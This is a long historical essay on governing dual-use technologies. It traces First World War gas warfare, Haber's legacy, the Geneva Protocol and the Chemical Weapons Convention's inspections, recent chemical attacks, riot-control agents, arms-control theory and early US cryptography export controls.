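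The 1899 Hague Declaration banned projectiles whose "sole" object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. This wording did not cover gas released from cylinders in a trench, because a cylinder is not a projectile, or shells that also scattered metal fragments, because spreading gas was not their only object. German officials and scientists used both arguments after the First World War. The Geneva Protocol closed both gaps in 1925.

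The Hague regulations on land warfare of 1899 and 1907 had no such gaps and prohibited "poison or poisoned weapons" of any kind. But *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (2017), by the legal historian Miloš Vec, shows that lawyers before 1915 took this to mean poisoning wells, food or blades, and that hardly any of them thought about gas. The French professor Frantz Despagnet was an exception, comparing poisoned air to poisoned water in 1905. Toward the end of the war another French professor, Antoine Pillet, argued that the poison rule covered only liquids and solids because states had dealt with gas in the narrower declaration, which would mean that the declaration had weakened the rule.

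German defenders of the attack also called it a reprisal, since French troops had fired grenades filled with an irritant in August 1914. Modern scholars reject this claim because Germany wanted to use gas for its own reasons. Vec also points out that calling the attack a reprisal meant conceding that the ban was valid, since a reprisal answers one breach of the law with another. Other defenders appealed to military necessity. In a 1902 manual, the General Staff had taught officers that a state at war may use any means that achieve its aim, subject to custom but not to international law.

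It is hard to know how much these legal arguments mattered in the spring of 1915. Haber told a parliamentary committee in 1923 that Falkenhayn had personally reviewed the legal question and had no doubts, but he was speaking eight years later and had his own conduct to defend. The historian Isabel Hull, whose work Vec draws on, found no document recording the precise motive for the decision. Lawyerly readings of the declaration may have reassured the generals beforehand, or Germans may have devised them afterwards as excuses.

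There are some signs that the wording of the Hague declaration influenced what the Germans did. The committee began with irritants partly because it thought them lawful, and the Germans seem to have used cylinders partly to stay technically within the declaration's terms and partly because they were short of shells. If so, the declaration affected the method of the attack without preventing it. That influence did not last, because by 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas in shells.

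The declaration also had no inspectors, court or penalties to enforce it. Outside pressure was weak too. The British commander, Sir John French, denounced the attack in a battle report as a breach of the Hague agreements, but Vec could find no official French protest. Censored newspapers on both sides printed little about gas. The only sanction available was retaliation, which in practice meant more gas. When the Red Cross appealed to all the warring powers to give up gas in February 1918, almost three years after Ypres, the Allies described their own use of it as a reprisal.

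### How quickly the Allies followed

Less than twenty-four hours after the German attack, Sir John French telegraphed London to ask for "similar means of most effective kind". Some British politicians questioned whether the attack justified a response in kind, but the new Ministry of Munitions soon had a chemical subcommittee, and British troops released chlorine at the Battle of Loos in September 1915. The five-month delay was due more to industrial limits than to moral objections. Britain produced about a tenth as much chlorine as Germany, and the military knew so little about British chemical firms that it took two months to find a supplier.

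France started from an even weaker position, because German troops had occupied the north-west, where much of its chemical industry lay, and it had bought its chlorine from Germany before the war. By July 1915 the government had set up a central service to direct research, factories and supply, and the following month the government began building chlorine works. French gunners surprised the Germans with lethal gas shells at Verdun in early 1916, and Germany replied with its own. The French army made most of these decisions with little reference to politicians, according to Renn (2017) in the *Introduction* to a centenary volume on chemical warfare. The United States had no gas programme when it entered the war in 1917. Its army found private suppliers unsatisfactory, built its own works and recruited several thousand chemists.

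In 1917 Haber warned the high command that using mustard gas, a new and more injurious agent, made sense only if Germany could win within a year, because the Allies would copy it and Germany would have no adequate protection against it. The army used it that July. France had its own version by June 1918, and when the war ended, American production capacity was growing faster than any other country's.

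By one count, gas injured 1.3 million people and killed about 90,000, less than one per cent of the roughly ten million soldiers who died in the war. Gas didn't decide the outcome, and each side's lead lasted only until the other caught up. Governments with very different industries and politics all adopted it within about three years, which partly fits Dafoe's argument about competition. But he expects a use to spread because it gives an advantage, whereas here the fear of being the only side without gas was enough, even when the advantage proved brief.

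### From war gas to pest control and Zyklon B

Haber wanted his wartime work to have a peacetime use. The blockade had left Germans hungry, and insects were spoiling grain in mills and stores. During the war he put soldiers who knew how to handle poison gas to work fumigating mills, region by region. On 11 November 1918, the day of the armistice, he told officers at the War Ministry that he wanted to turn "the means of extermination into sources of new prosperity".

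Haber also wanted to hide his chemical weapons research, which the Treaty of Versailles barred in Germany. He had expected such a ban, and he arranged for his institute's pharmacological department to move to a government institute for agriculture and forestry, where it attracted less suspicion. The German army secretly paid for it. The laboratory used the same staff and equipment to test gases for killing pests and for military use. Allied inspectors could make only occasional checks, Schmaltz told Nachrichten aus der Chemie, and any who visited would have found a laboratory that really was working on pest control.

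Zyklon B, a cyanide fumigant, came out of this network. Ferdinand Flury, a toxicologist who had worked on war gases under Haber, helped develop it, and the chemical company Degussa had a share in the patent. Schmaltz says it was meant to protect the army's large food stores from pests. It was never a battlefield weapon. In the Second World War the SS used it to murder Jews, Sinti and Roma in Auschwitz and other camps. Haber, who came from a Jewish family, had resigned in 1933 in protest at the dismissal of Jewish colleagues and died the following January.

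Haber's biographer, the historian Margit Szöllösi-Janze, argues that he could not control the exchange of knowledge and people he had set up between war and farming, though he believed he could. The network he had built drew in ministries, companies and laboratories, some working openly and some in secret, and its products were available to later users whose aims he had never imagined. Even gas warfare, as he conceived it, was limited to the battlefield. Hans Bredow had made a comparable mistake with radio when he designed a system on the assumption that people like himself would go on running it.

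Her argument is persuasive about Haber's loss of control, but it explains less about the murders. The SS did not need a scientist to convert Zyklon B back into a weapon, because companies already sold it as a poison for fumigation. The buyer's purpose had changed. The Nazi state also shot enormous numbers of people and killed others with engine exhaust, so the genocide didn't depend on this product. A stricter separation of military and civilian research in the 1920s might have kept Zyklon B from existing in that form, but it would not have removed the intention to kill or the other means of doing so.

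### Ammonia, which went the other way

The synthesis of ammonia is a good test of how far Szöllösi-Janze's argument extends, because it involved the same man and industry. In 1909 Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. He sold the method to BASF, where Carl Bosch and Alwin Mittasch had turned it into an industrial process by 1912. Ammonia is used to make both nitrogen fertiliser and the nitric acid that goes into explosives, and the army needed ammonia urgently when the blockade cut off Chilean saltpetre. Haber helped negotiate the contracts for large new plants.

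Historians commonly hold that without this process Germany would have run out of munitions in 1915. This assumes that neither rationing nor substitutes would have filled the gap. If the claim is roughly right, a process now known for feeding people contributed to far more deaths in that war than poison gas did, because high explosives killed many more soldiers.

Yet fertiliser became the main lasting use of the process. Renn notes that it is still the basis of fertiliser production, and that without it agriculture could not feed a world population of more than seven billion. Demand was probably the reason, since farmers buy fertiliser every year, while an army's need for explosives falls sharply when a war ends. No treaty or regulator brought this about, and the plants could still supply explosives in the next war.

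Szöllösi-Janze seems to be right that nobody controlled these conversions, but a lack of control did not always lead to coercive use. Drift from one use to another is also a poor measure of harm. Ammonia drifted towards war and then back to civilian use. Zyklon B probably never drifted, because most of what its makers sold still went to kill insects and lice, but the rest was enough for mass murder.

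### Demand, profit or Haber

German dye firms had chlorine and skilled chemists for years before 1914 but did not use them to make weapons. The army ran some secret experiments before the war, without success. The industry's capacity therefore cannot by itself explain the turn to weapons, though it helps explain why Germany could act first.

The army's demand and the firms' interest are harder to separate, because the war created both at once. The firms turned down explosives work in August 1914, when they expected a short war, but by October their plants were idle, and Bayer and another dye firm, Höchst, were experimenting with irritants. Renn also observes that using by-products of explosives manufacture as weapons suited the industry. Profit, or at least the wish to keep plants and staff occupied, evidently motivated the firms. But the embargo and blockade had produced that motive, and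 it could not make reluctant generals use gas. The generals became interested in lethal chemicals after the front had stopped moving.

Unlike Germany, France had no idle dye industry looking for orders, and the US army built its own works because private firms had disappointed it. Neither country had an equivalent of Fritz Haber when it began. Both still created large gas programmes, which suggests that military demand was enough to convert an industry once an enemy had used the weapon. But both countries were responding to an attack or joining a gas war already under way, so their cases can't show what would make a state use gas first.

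Haber probably affected when and how gas warfare began more than whether it began. Some use of chemicals was likely without him, since Nernst and Duisberg had started earlier and Falkenhayn was already asking for lethal agents. But a large chlorine attack in April 1915 is much harder to imagine without someone who could persuade the officers, deal with the firms and recruit the scientists.

Of these causes, the demands of a stalemated war probably mattered most. They made the generals willing to listen to Haber and to try a weapon they disliked. Fear of an enemy's gas then led countries that lacked Germany's industry to take up gas weapons too. Germany stopped mass-producing gas when the fighting ended, but this is weaker evidence for the role of wartime demand than it seems. Defeat and the Versailles ban came at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from the German case which of them stopped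 production.

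## Chemical weapons treaties: what made a ban workable

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poisonous gases and bacteria in war. It left every country free to make and store them, and it provided no inspectors. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many other members reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the result as "more of a no-first-use pledge" than a limit on production.

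The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it for fifty years. American firms that had made poison gas in the First World War successfully lobbied the Senate against ratification, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

The protocol soon failed in Africa and Asia. Italy, a party to it, sprayed mustard gas from aircraft over Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used chemical weapons more than 2,000 times between 1937 and 1945, mostly in China. But armies in Europe hardly used gas on the battlefield during the Second World War, although they had thousands of tons of mustard gas and Germany also had new, far deadlier nerve agents.

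### Why European armies held back

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why the major powers did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Britain and France told Germany in September 1939 that they would observe the Geneva Protocol if Germany did, and Germany agreed. In 1943 President Roosevelt threatened full retaliation against any Axis country that used gas. Japan's conduct fits this explanation well, because its army gassed Chinese troops, who could not reply in kind, but held back against the Americans. Italy's earlier use of gas against Ethiopia, which had none, fits it too.

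Deterrence is an incomplete explanation, since both sides bombed cities even though the other could bomb back. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with city bombing and submarine warfare in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) and concluded that the habits of the armed forces mattered more. Officers who disliked gas had not trained or planned for it, and it would have slowed down an army that wanted to advance quickly. This explains the first two years of the war well, but is less convincing for 1944, when Britain and the United States had large stocks and the aircraft to deliver them.

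In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price, another political scientist, attributed the restraint to a taboo. He argued that the Hague declaration of 1899 set gas apart before anyone had a workable gas weapon, and that the Geneva Protocol later strengthened the expectation that a decent government would not use it first. He did not think gas was banned for being uniquely cruel, since high explosives also maim and kill horribly. Price argued that the stigma also helped cause the unreadiness, because generals saw little point in preparing for a weapon their governments might never let them use. He thought Europeans applied the rule mainly to wars among countries they considered civilised, which would explain why it did so little to protect Ethiopia.

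In June 1940 the head of the British army, Sir John Dill, proposed using mustard gas against German troops if they landed in England, and Churchill supported the preparations. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. "It is absurd to consider morality on this topic," he wrote. The planners advised against it, mainly because they doubted that gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate.

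The taboo clearly did not bind Churchill, and his advisers argued mostly about military results. Fear of retaliation and doubts about gas's usefulness were therefore probably the main restraints. But Price's account, unlike the others, can explain why gas needed a special decision by the prime minister when a bigger high-explosive bomb did not. The protocol may also have made deterrence easier by giving both sides an obvious limit. As the economist Thomas Schelling observed, "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" invites arguments about how much and where.

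### What counts as a chemical weapon

Restraint that depends on fear of retaliation protects only those who can retaliate. In the 1980s Iraq, a party to the Geneva Protocol, used gas on a large scale against Iran, and in 1988 it gassed its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja. Both superpowers still held huge stockpiles, which the protocol allowed.

Negotiators in Geneva began discussing a complete ban in the early 1970s. The United States insisted on compulsory inspections, and the talks sped up after the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. It bans developing, producing, possessing, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. It also created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

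The negotiators could not simply ban poisonous chemicals. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, is one chemical step from mustard gas, and waterworks need chlorine. Nor would a list of banned substances have been enough, because chemists could invent something that was not on it. The Convention instead relies on the general purpose criterion, a rule that bans toxic chemicals according to the purpose they are held for. Article II, which the OPCW publishes with the rest of the treaty, counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes are:

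- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Intentions are easy to lie about, so the article also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to suit the stated purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's authority for the Convention, explains that this objective test guards against abuse of the test of intent. For example, a laboratory can hold a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but a government with tons of it could not credibly give the same reason.

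Under this rule, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose for it, whatever container it is in. Germany's excuses about cylinders and shells would therefore fail.

### Declarations and inspections

A rule about purposes gives inspectors little idea of where to look, so the Convention also sorts chemicals of particular concern into three lists, called schedules. These determine what companies must report and which plants inspectors may visit. The ban itself extends to chemicals outside the schedules. Chlorine, for example, is unlisted but counts as a chemical weapon when someone drops it on a village.

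These are the main terms for industry, as the Office of Technology Assessment set them out in 1993:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Warfare agents and their last-stage ingredients | Potential agents and other key ingredients | Older agents and other ingredients | Unlisted carbon compounds |
| Commercial use | Low or none | Low to moderate | High | High |
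| Yearly output that requires a report | 100 g | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 30 tonnes | 30 or 200 tonnes |
| Yearly output that allows inspection | 10 kg | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Notice of a routine visit | 24 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Length of a routine visit | Set by agreement | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Companies report to their own government, which passes the figures to The Hague. Inspectors then visit a selection of plants to check the figures and look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. The burden on American companies was modest. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1997 that about 2,000 American sites would have to file declarations, according to the hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). More than 90 per cent of them would need only a three-page form giving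 a location and a range of output. He expected inspectors to visit about 40 commercial sites a year.

A member that suspects cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, declared or not. The host may limit what the inspectors see by locking up data or covering equipment, but it must make some effort to address the suspicion. No government used this power in the Convention's first twenty-five years, though it looks like the strongest the Convention grants. Congress weakened it in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* had urged Congress not to weaken the treaty's verification in this way. Other governments could now cite the law as a precedent for keeping inspectors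 out.

### Why manufacturers supported it

The American chemical industry had helped defeat the Geneva Protocol in the Senate, but its main trade association began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. It lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention until the Senate approved it in 1997, even though the treaty meant accepting foreign inspectors, whom private companies rarely welcome.

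The Office of Technology Assessment traces the change to the Vietnam War, when public anger about napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their image. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members owned more than 90 per cent of American capacity, had three reasons for its decision in 1978. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They expected a treaty of some kind and preferred to help write it. They also thought that supporting a ban would improve their reputation and that opposing one would seriously damage it.

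The chemical industry helped write the treaty. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra where diplomats met representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry forum then met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American association's working group, said it managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty needed. Companies tested the forms and held mock inspections. The final text provided for advance notice, limits on the number and length of routine visits, and agreements on what inspectors could see at particular plants.

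In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. Industry proposed random visits to every plant in the world capable of making warfare agents or their ingredients, which would have made cheating harder and put foreign competitors under the same rules. The negotiators accepted part of this proposal. The US government had at first liked the idea, but it helped to narrow it to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites.

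By 1997 companies also had sales to protect. The Convention restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries outside it, so some exporters would have lost customers if the United States had refused to join. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* records that Fred Webber, the association's president, warned in a letter that the industry stood to lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". President Clinton (1997) made the same argument in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. But the industry exported about $60 billion of chemicals a year, so even $600 million would have been only one per cent. The threat also arose years after the association had chosen to support a treaty, so it can explain the urgency of the lobbying in 1997 better than why the industry wanted a treaty in the first place.

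The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, suggested that manufacturers supported it because they hoped to sell dangerous products to countries like Iran. It pointed to Article XI, which promotes peaceful trade in chemicals among members. Webber told the senators that he was "outraged" by the charge, and Reinsch testified that the United States would keep its existing export controls on Iran and Libya even if they joined. The suspicion had some basis, since the Office of Technology Assessment had said in 1993 that the treaty might eventually loosen some American export controls and that this would give industry a strong incentive to support it. Neither the critics nor the hearing produced evidence that manufacturers aimed to sell to hostile governments.

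A better objection was that the association may not have spoken for many of the companies the treaty would affect. Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official, testified at the hearing that most of the companies directly affected had either never heard of the treaty or paid it little attention. A lawyer for one biotechnology firm told her that companies that did not manufacture chemicals would not be inspected, but in fact a challenge inspection could take place anywhere. She also warned that a spy among the inspectors could collect a useful sample by wiping a surface with a handkerchief. The large manufacturers had heard such warnings for years and had tested the procedures themselves, so their judgement that the risk was tolerable deserves some weight, though it is weaker evidence about firms in other industries.

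Those industries did not always agree to inspections. Associations of American drug and biotechnology companies supported ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. A few years later, American companies in both industries opposed on-site inspections under the biological weapons treaty. Harris's *Concluding Observations*, the closing chapter of *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, counts their opposition among the obstacles to those inspections. Their position evidently depended on the treaty, and they were readier to accept visits under one that seldom touched their main secrets.

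### Destroyed stockpiles and new attacks

On 7 July 2023 workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the American stockpile. The OPCW (2023) then confirmed that members had destroyed every weapon they had declared, 72,304 tonnes. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the Convention. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection, though the declared total excludes any weapons that governments hid.

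Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but hid some of its weapons. It joined after a sarin attack near Damascus killed between 600 and 1,300 people and the United States threatened air strikes. Foreign ships carried the declared stockpile out of the country during the civil war, and specialists neutralised the most dangerous part at sea. But chemical attacks continued. CCTV+'s *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021) reports that in April 2020 an OPCW investigation team blamed the Syrian military for chemical attacks on Al-Lataminah in March 2017. The team found that the air force had used both sarin and chlorine.

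Syria's punishment was mild. In April 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights in the organisation, over objections from China and others that the move was political (The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* analyses the decision). Russia protected its Syrian ally and could veto anything stronger in the UN Security Council.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

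Novichok agents were not on any schedule at the time, though the general purpose criterion already covered them. Members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. This closed a gap in the lists, but earlier listing would probably not have prevented the attack. An assassin needs far less nerve agent than the 100 grams at which a producer must report. Routine inspections are designed to detect production on a military scale and cannot detect a secret laboratory that makes enough for one murder.

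The accusations about Ukraine mostly concern CS, a common tear gas. Soldiers can drop CS grenades from drones to force enemy troops out of trenches and into the line of fire. *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (Meduza, 2026) says the OPCW confirmed in 2024 that someone had used CS in Ukraine. In November 2026 Ukraine released a 79-page investigation that blamed Russian troops for an attack in September 2024. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW judged Ukraine's handling of the evidence to have met its standards. Russia's envoy replied that the investigation relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

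The presence of CS is well established because an outside body confirmed it in laboratory tests. The evidence for who carried out the attack comes from an investigation by one side in the war, though outsiders have approved its methods. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 such cases, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN (2026), but no outside body could easily check that figure. Russia accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals too, and its envoy says it regularly sends evidence to the OPCW, according to RIA Novosti (2026). *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that in late November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

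In most of these cases, as in Ethiopia and China in the 1930s, the victims could not retaliate with chemical weapons. They included Syrian villagers and a retired spy and his daughter. The Convention replaced deterrence with a legal ban, but its members have seldom been willing to impose heavy penalties on a government that breaks it.

### What police may do that armies may not

The Convention forbids armies to use tear gas "as a method of warfare". A government's police may still use it on crowds of the country's own citizens, because law enforcement is one of the Convention's permitted purposes.

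There are reasons to ban tear gas in war but allow police to use it. Soldiers under attack cannot easily tell tear gas from a lethal gas and may respond with something worse. In the First World War, armies used irritants before they used chlorine. Tear gas can also help an army kill people, as it did in Vietnam when American forces used it to drive fighters out of bunkers. But police who use gas to disperse a riot might otherwise have used batons or guns, and the crowd can normally leave.

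The Chemical Weapons Convention allows riot control agents for law enforcement but does not define "law enforcement", so a government can describe suppressing a peaceful protest as law enforcement. The Convention defines riot control agents as chemicals not listed in its schedules that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects that soon disappear. Members must declare which ones they hold. Inspectors do not check whether police fired them into a closed room or at people who had done nothing wrong, so any limit on such use has to come from domestic courts or human rights law.

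The exemption also raised the question of whether police could use stronger chemicals. In October 2002 Russian special forces pumped an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system into a Moscow theatre where armed men were holding hundreds of hostages. The chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Doctors give patients drugs of this kind safely by controlling each dose, which is impossible in a room full of people who breathe at different rates and sit at different distances from the vents.

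In December 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that these chemicals do not fit the Convention's definition of riot control agents, because they act mainly on the brain and nerves and their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. The advisers had also warned that an aerosol could have a very low margin of safety. The members concluded that police use of these aerosols did not meet the treaty's requirement that the type of chemical suit the purpose.

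The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. According to TASS, Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision contradicted the Convention and did not name the chemicals it covered. He put their number at about 10,000, including products for farming and medicine. The second objection is weak because the decision restricts only aerosols for law enforcement, which does not affect farms or hospitals. The first is stronger because members adopted the decision as an understanding of the existing text, without amending the treaty, so a government that voted against it can dispute that interpretation. The decision also does not restrict tear gas, or the use of these drugs in forms other than aerosols.

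### What made chemicals easier to control

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments agreed to inspections of chemical plants but not of biological laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe separate two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use, and *integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

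Distinguishability, or how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones, can be judged by what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from civilian to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo vessel needs, so spies or satellites can identify it, but it is hard to tell from the outside what a vat in a chemical plant is used for. The detection problem is that when military and civilian uses look alike, a government needs closer monitoring to catch a rival that cheats.

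Integration makes monitoring more dangerous for the country that accepts it. An inspector at a nuclear fuel plant learns little about tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn how to defeat many different drones or take home a competitor's trade secrets. This disclosure problem can deter even a government that does not intend to cheat.

The two properties combine in four ways:

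| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Disclosure is the main problem, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Detection is the main problem, as with nuclear technology | Both problems at once: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases. Five of these fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Governments reached almost no arms control agreements on them. The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a large scale. Vaynman and Volpe expect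 AI to fall into the dead zone too.

Technologies that moved between categories provide the best evidence, because more of the surrounding politics stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers could not agree to freeze their missile forces, partly because the Soviet Union launched satellites and warheads on the same rockets from the same sites. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos, while space rockets were larger and used separate launch sites. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the two governments agreed on limits without on-site inspections. Space technology moved in the opposite direction: by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Relations between the superpowers also changed over these years, so the comparisons are suggestive, but they are better evidence than a simple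 count of treaties.

In their supplement, Vaynman and Volpe code chemicals as a technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, with low integration in armed forces and high integration in the civilian economy. Specialised units handled poison gas, and few other military tasks depended on it, whereas nearly every industry used chemicals. This combination does not fit neatly into any of the four boxes, but Vaynman and Volpe put it in the detection box, where they expect agreements to be possible if inspectors can get close enough. Both treaties broadly fit this expectation. The Geneva Protocol avoided the detection problem by banning only use, which is easier to see than production, and the Convention dealt with it through inspections.

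Yet the supplement gives biotechnology since 1953 the same three codes and puts it in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe justify the difference by asking whether military or commercial secrecy weighed more in each negotiation. Chemical manufacturing was an old industry with relatively few secrets left to steal by the 1990s, and domestic regulators already inspected it. Biotechnology firms were making new discoveries and guarded them closely. This explanation is plausible, and the record of industry lobbying supports it. But it means the two dimensions did not predict the different outcomes by themselves. Vaynman and Volpe had to look at the negotiations first, and their explanation ended up depending on each industry's age and regulation.

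The trade-secrets explanation also fits the failed biological inspection talks of around 2001 better than it fits the original treaty, signed in 1972. Commercial genetic engineering took off only after 1973, so its trade secrets can hardly have kept inspections out of that treaty. Soviet resistance to intrusive visits is a simpler reason for their absence.

A weapon with few military uses is easy to give up as well as easy to inspect. Generals had doubted the value of gas since 1915, and Congress voted in 1985 to end American production of chemical weapons and begin destroying the stockpile, before negotiators had settled the inspection rules. Low integration may therefore have helped the Convention less by keeping secrets safe than by ensuring that few officers wanted to keep the weapon. The chemical case cannot show which effect mattered more. Vaynman and Volpe treat technology as one influence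 among several, so their account allows for both.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory concerns bargains between states that fear each other's armies. Governments accept inspections because they want to know what a rival is building. They have much less reason to demand access to a foreign police stockpile, since tear gas used by riot police doesn't threaten other countries. Even if a treaty would be easy to verify, citizens would remain unprotected if no government wanted to negotiate it. Vaynman and Volpe also left communications and cryptography out of their 24 technologies, because neither is a weapon or a platform for one.

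## Cryptography: courts, commerce and the spread of encryption

Unlike gas, encryption protects the person who uses it, so governments feared that it would help foreign armies, criminals and their own citizens keep secrets too well. Some governments tried to keep encryption weak or scarce, and others tried to build in a way to read what people had encrypted.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. In older systems the sender and recipient used the same key and had to exchange it secretly beforehand. An embassy could send the key by courier, but a shop could not do that for each of a million customers. Public-key cryptography solves this problem with a pair of keys. The recipient publishes the public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret the private key, which is needed to unscramble it.

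A toy version of RSA, the best-known method, shows how this works. The owner multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, publishes the product, 33, along with the exponent 3, and keeps a second exponent, 7, secret. To send the number 4, a correspondent raises it to the power 3 to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. The exponents undo each other because 3 × 7 is one more than 20, and 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). An eavesdropper who wants the secret exponent must therefore split 33 into its two primes. That is easy with 33, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly split one of that size.

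Web browsers use public-key methods to agree with a site on a temporary shared key. In end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company that carries or stores the data cannot read it.

### Open publication in the 1970s

Before the 1970s, most advanced work on ciphers took place in secret at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and its counterparts abroad. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography in an ordinary engineering journal. New America, a Washington think tank, says the argument over the public's right to use encryption began with that discovery.

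The NSA's response was partly unofficial. One of its employees told an engineers' society that a talk by Hellman's Stanford group could break export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a University of Wisconsin professor's patent application, but backed down after he protested.

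Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the same ideas between 1970 and 1974, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. By then, browsers around the world were using the published American version to protect card payments. Because the mathematics was the same, publication must explain much of the difference in adoption, although the Americans also had a computer industry nearby that was eager to use the idea.

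The US government also encouraged civilian use. Banks needed to protect money transfers, and in 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher from IBM that anyone could study and use. Its keys were 56 bits long, which critics considered too short even then.

### Munitions, PGP and the Clipper chip

The US Munitions List had included encryption since 1954, when hardly anyone but armies and diplomats bought it. Americans could use any cipher within the country, but companies needed a State Department licence to sell one abroad, as they did to export weapons.

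Officials limited the strength of exported encryption mainly by restricting key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1992 the NSA and a software trade association agreed on quick export approval for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape therefore made two versions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used spare computers to break a 40-bit session in eight days. Most Americans also used the weak version because the strong one was troublesome to obtain, so the export rule reduced their security too.

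Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, released an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It gave ordinary people strong encryption for email and files, and within days copies had spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating him for exporting munitions without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the whole program as a book, since the export rules did not restrict books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

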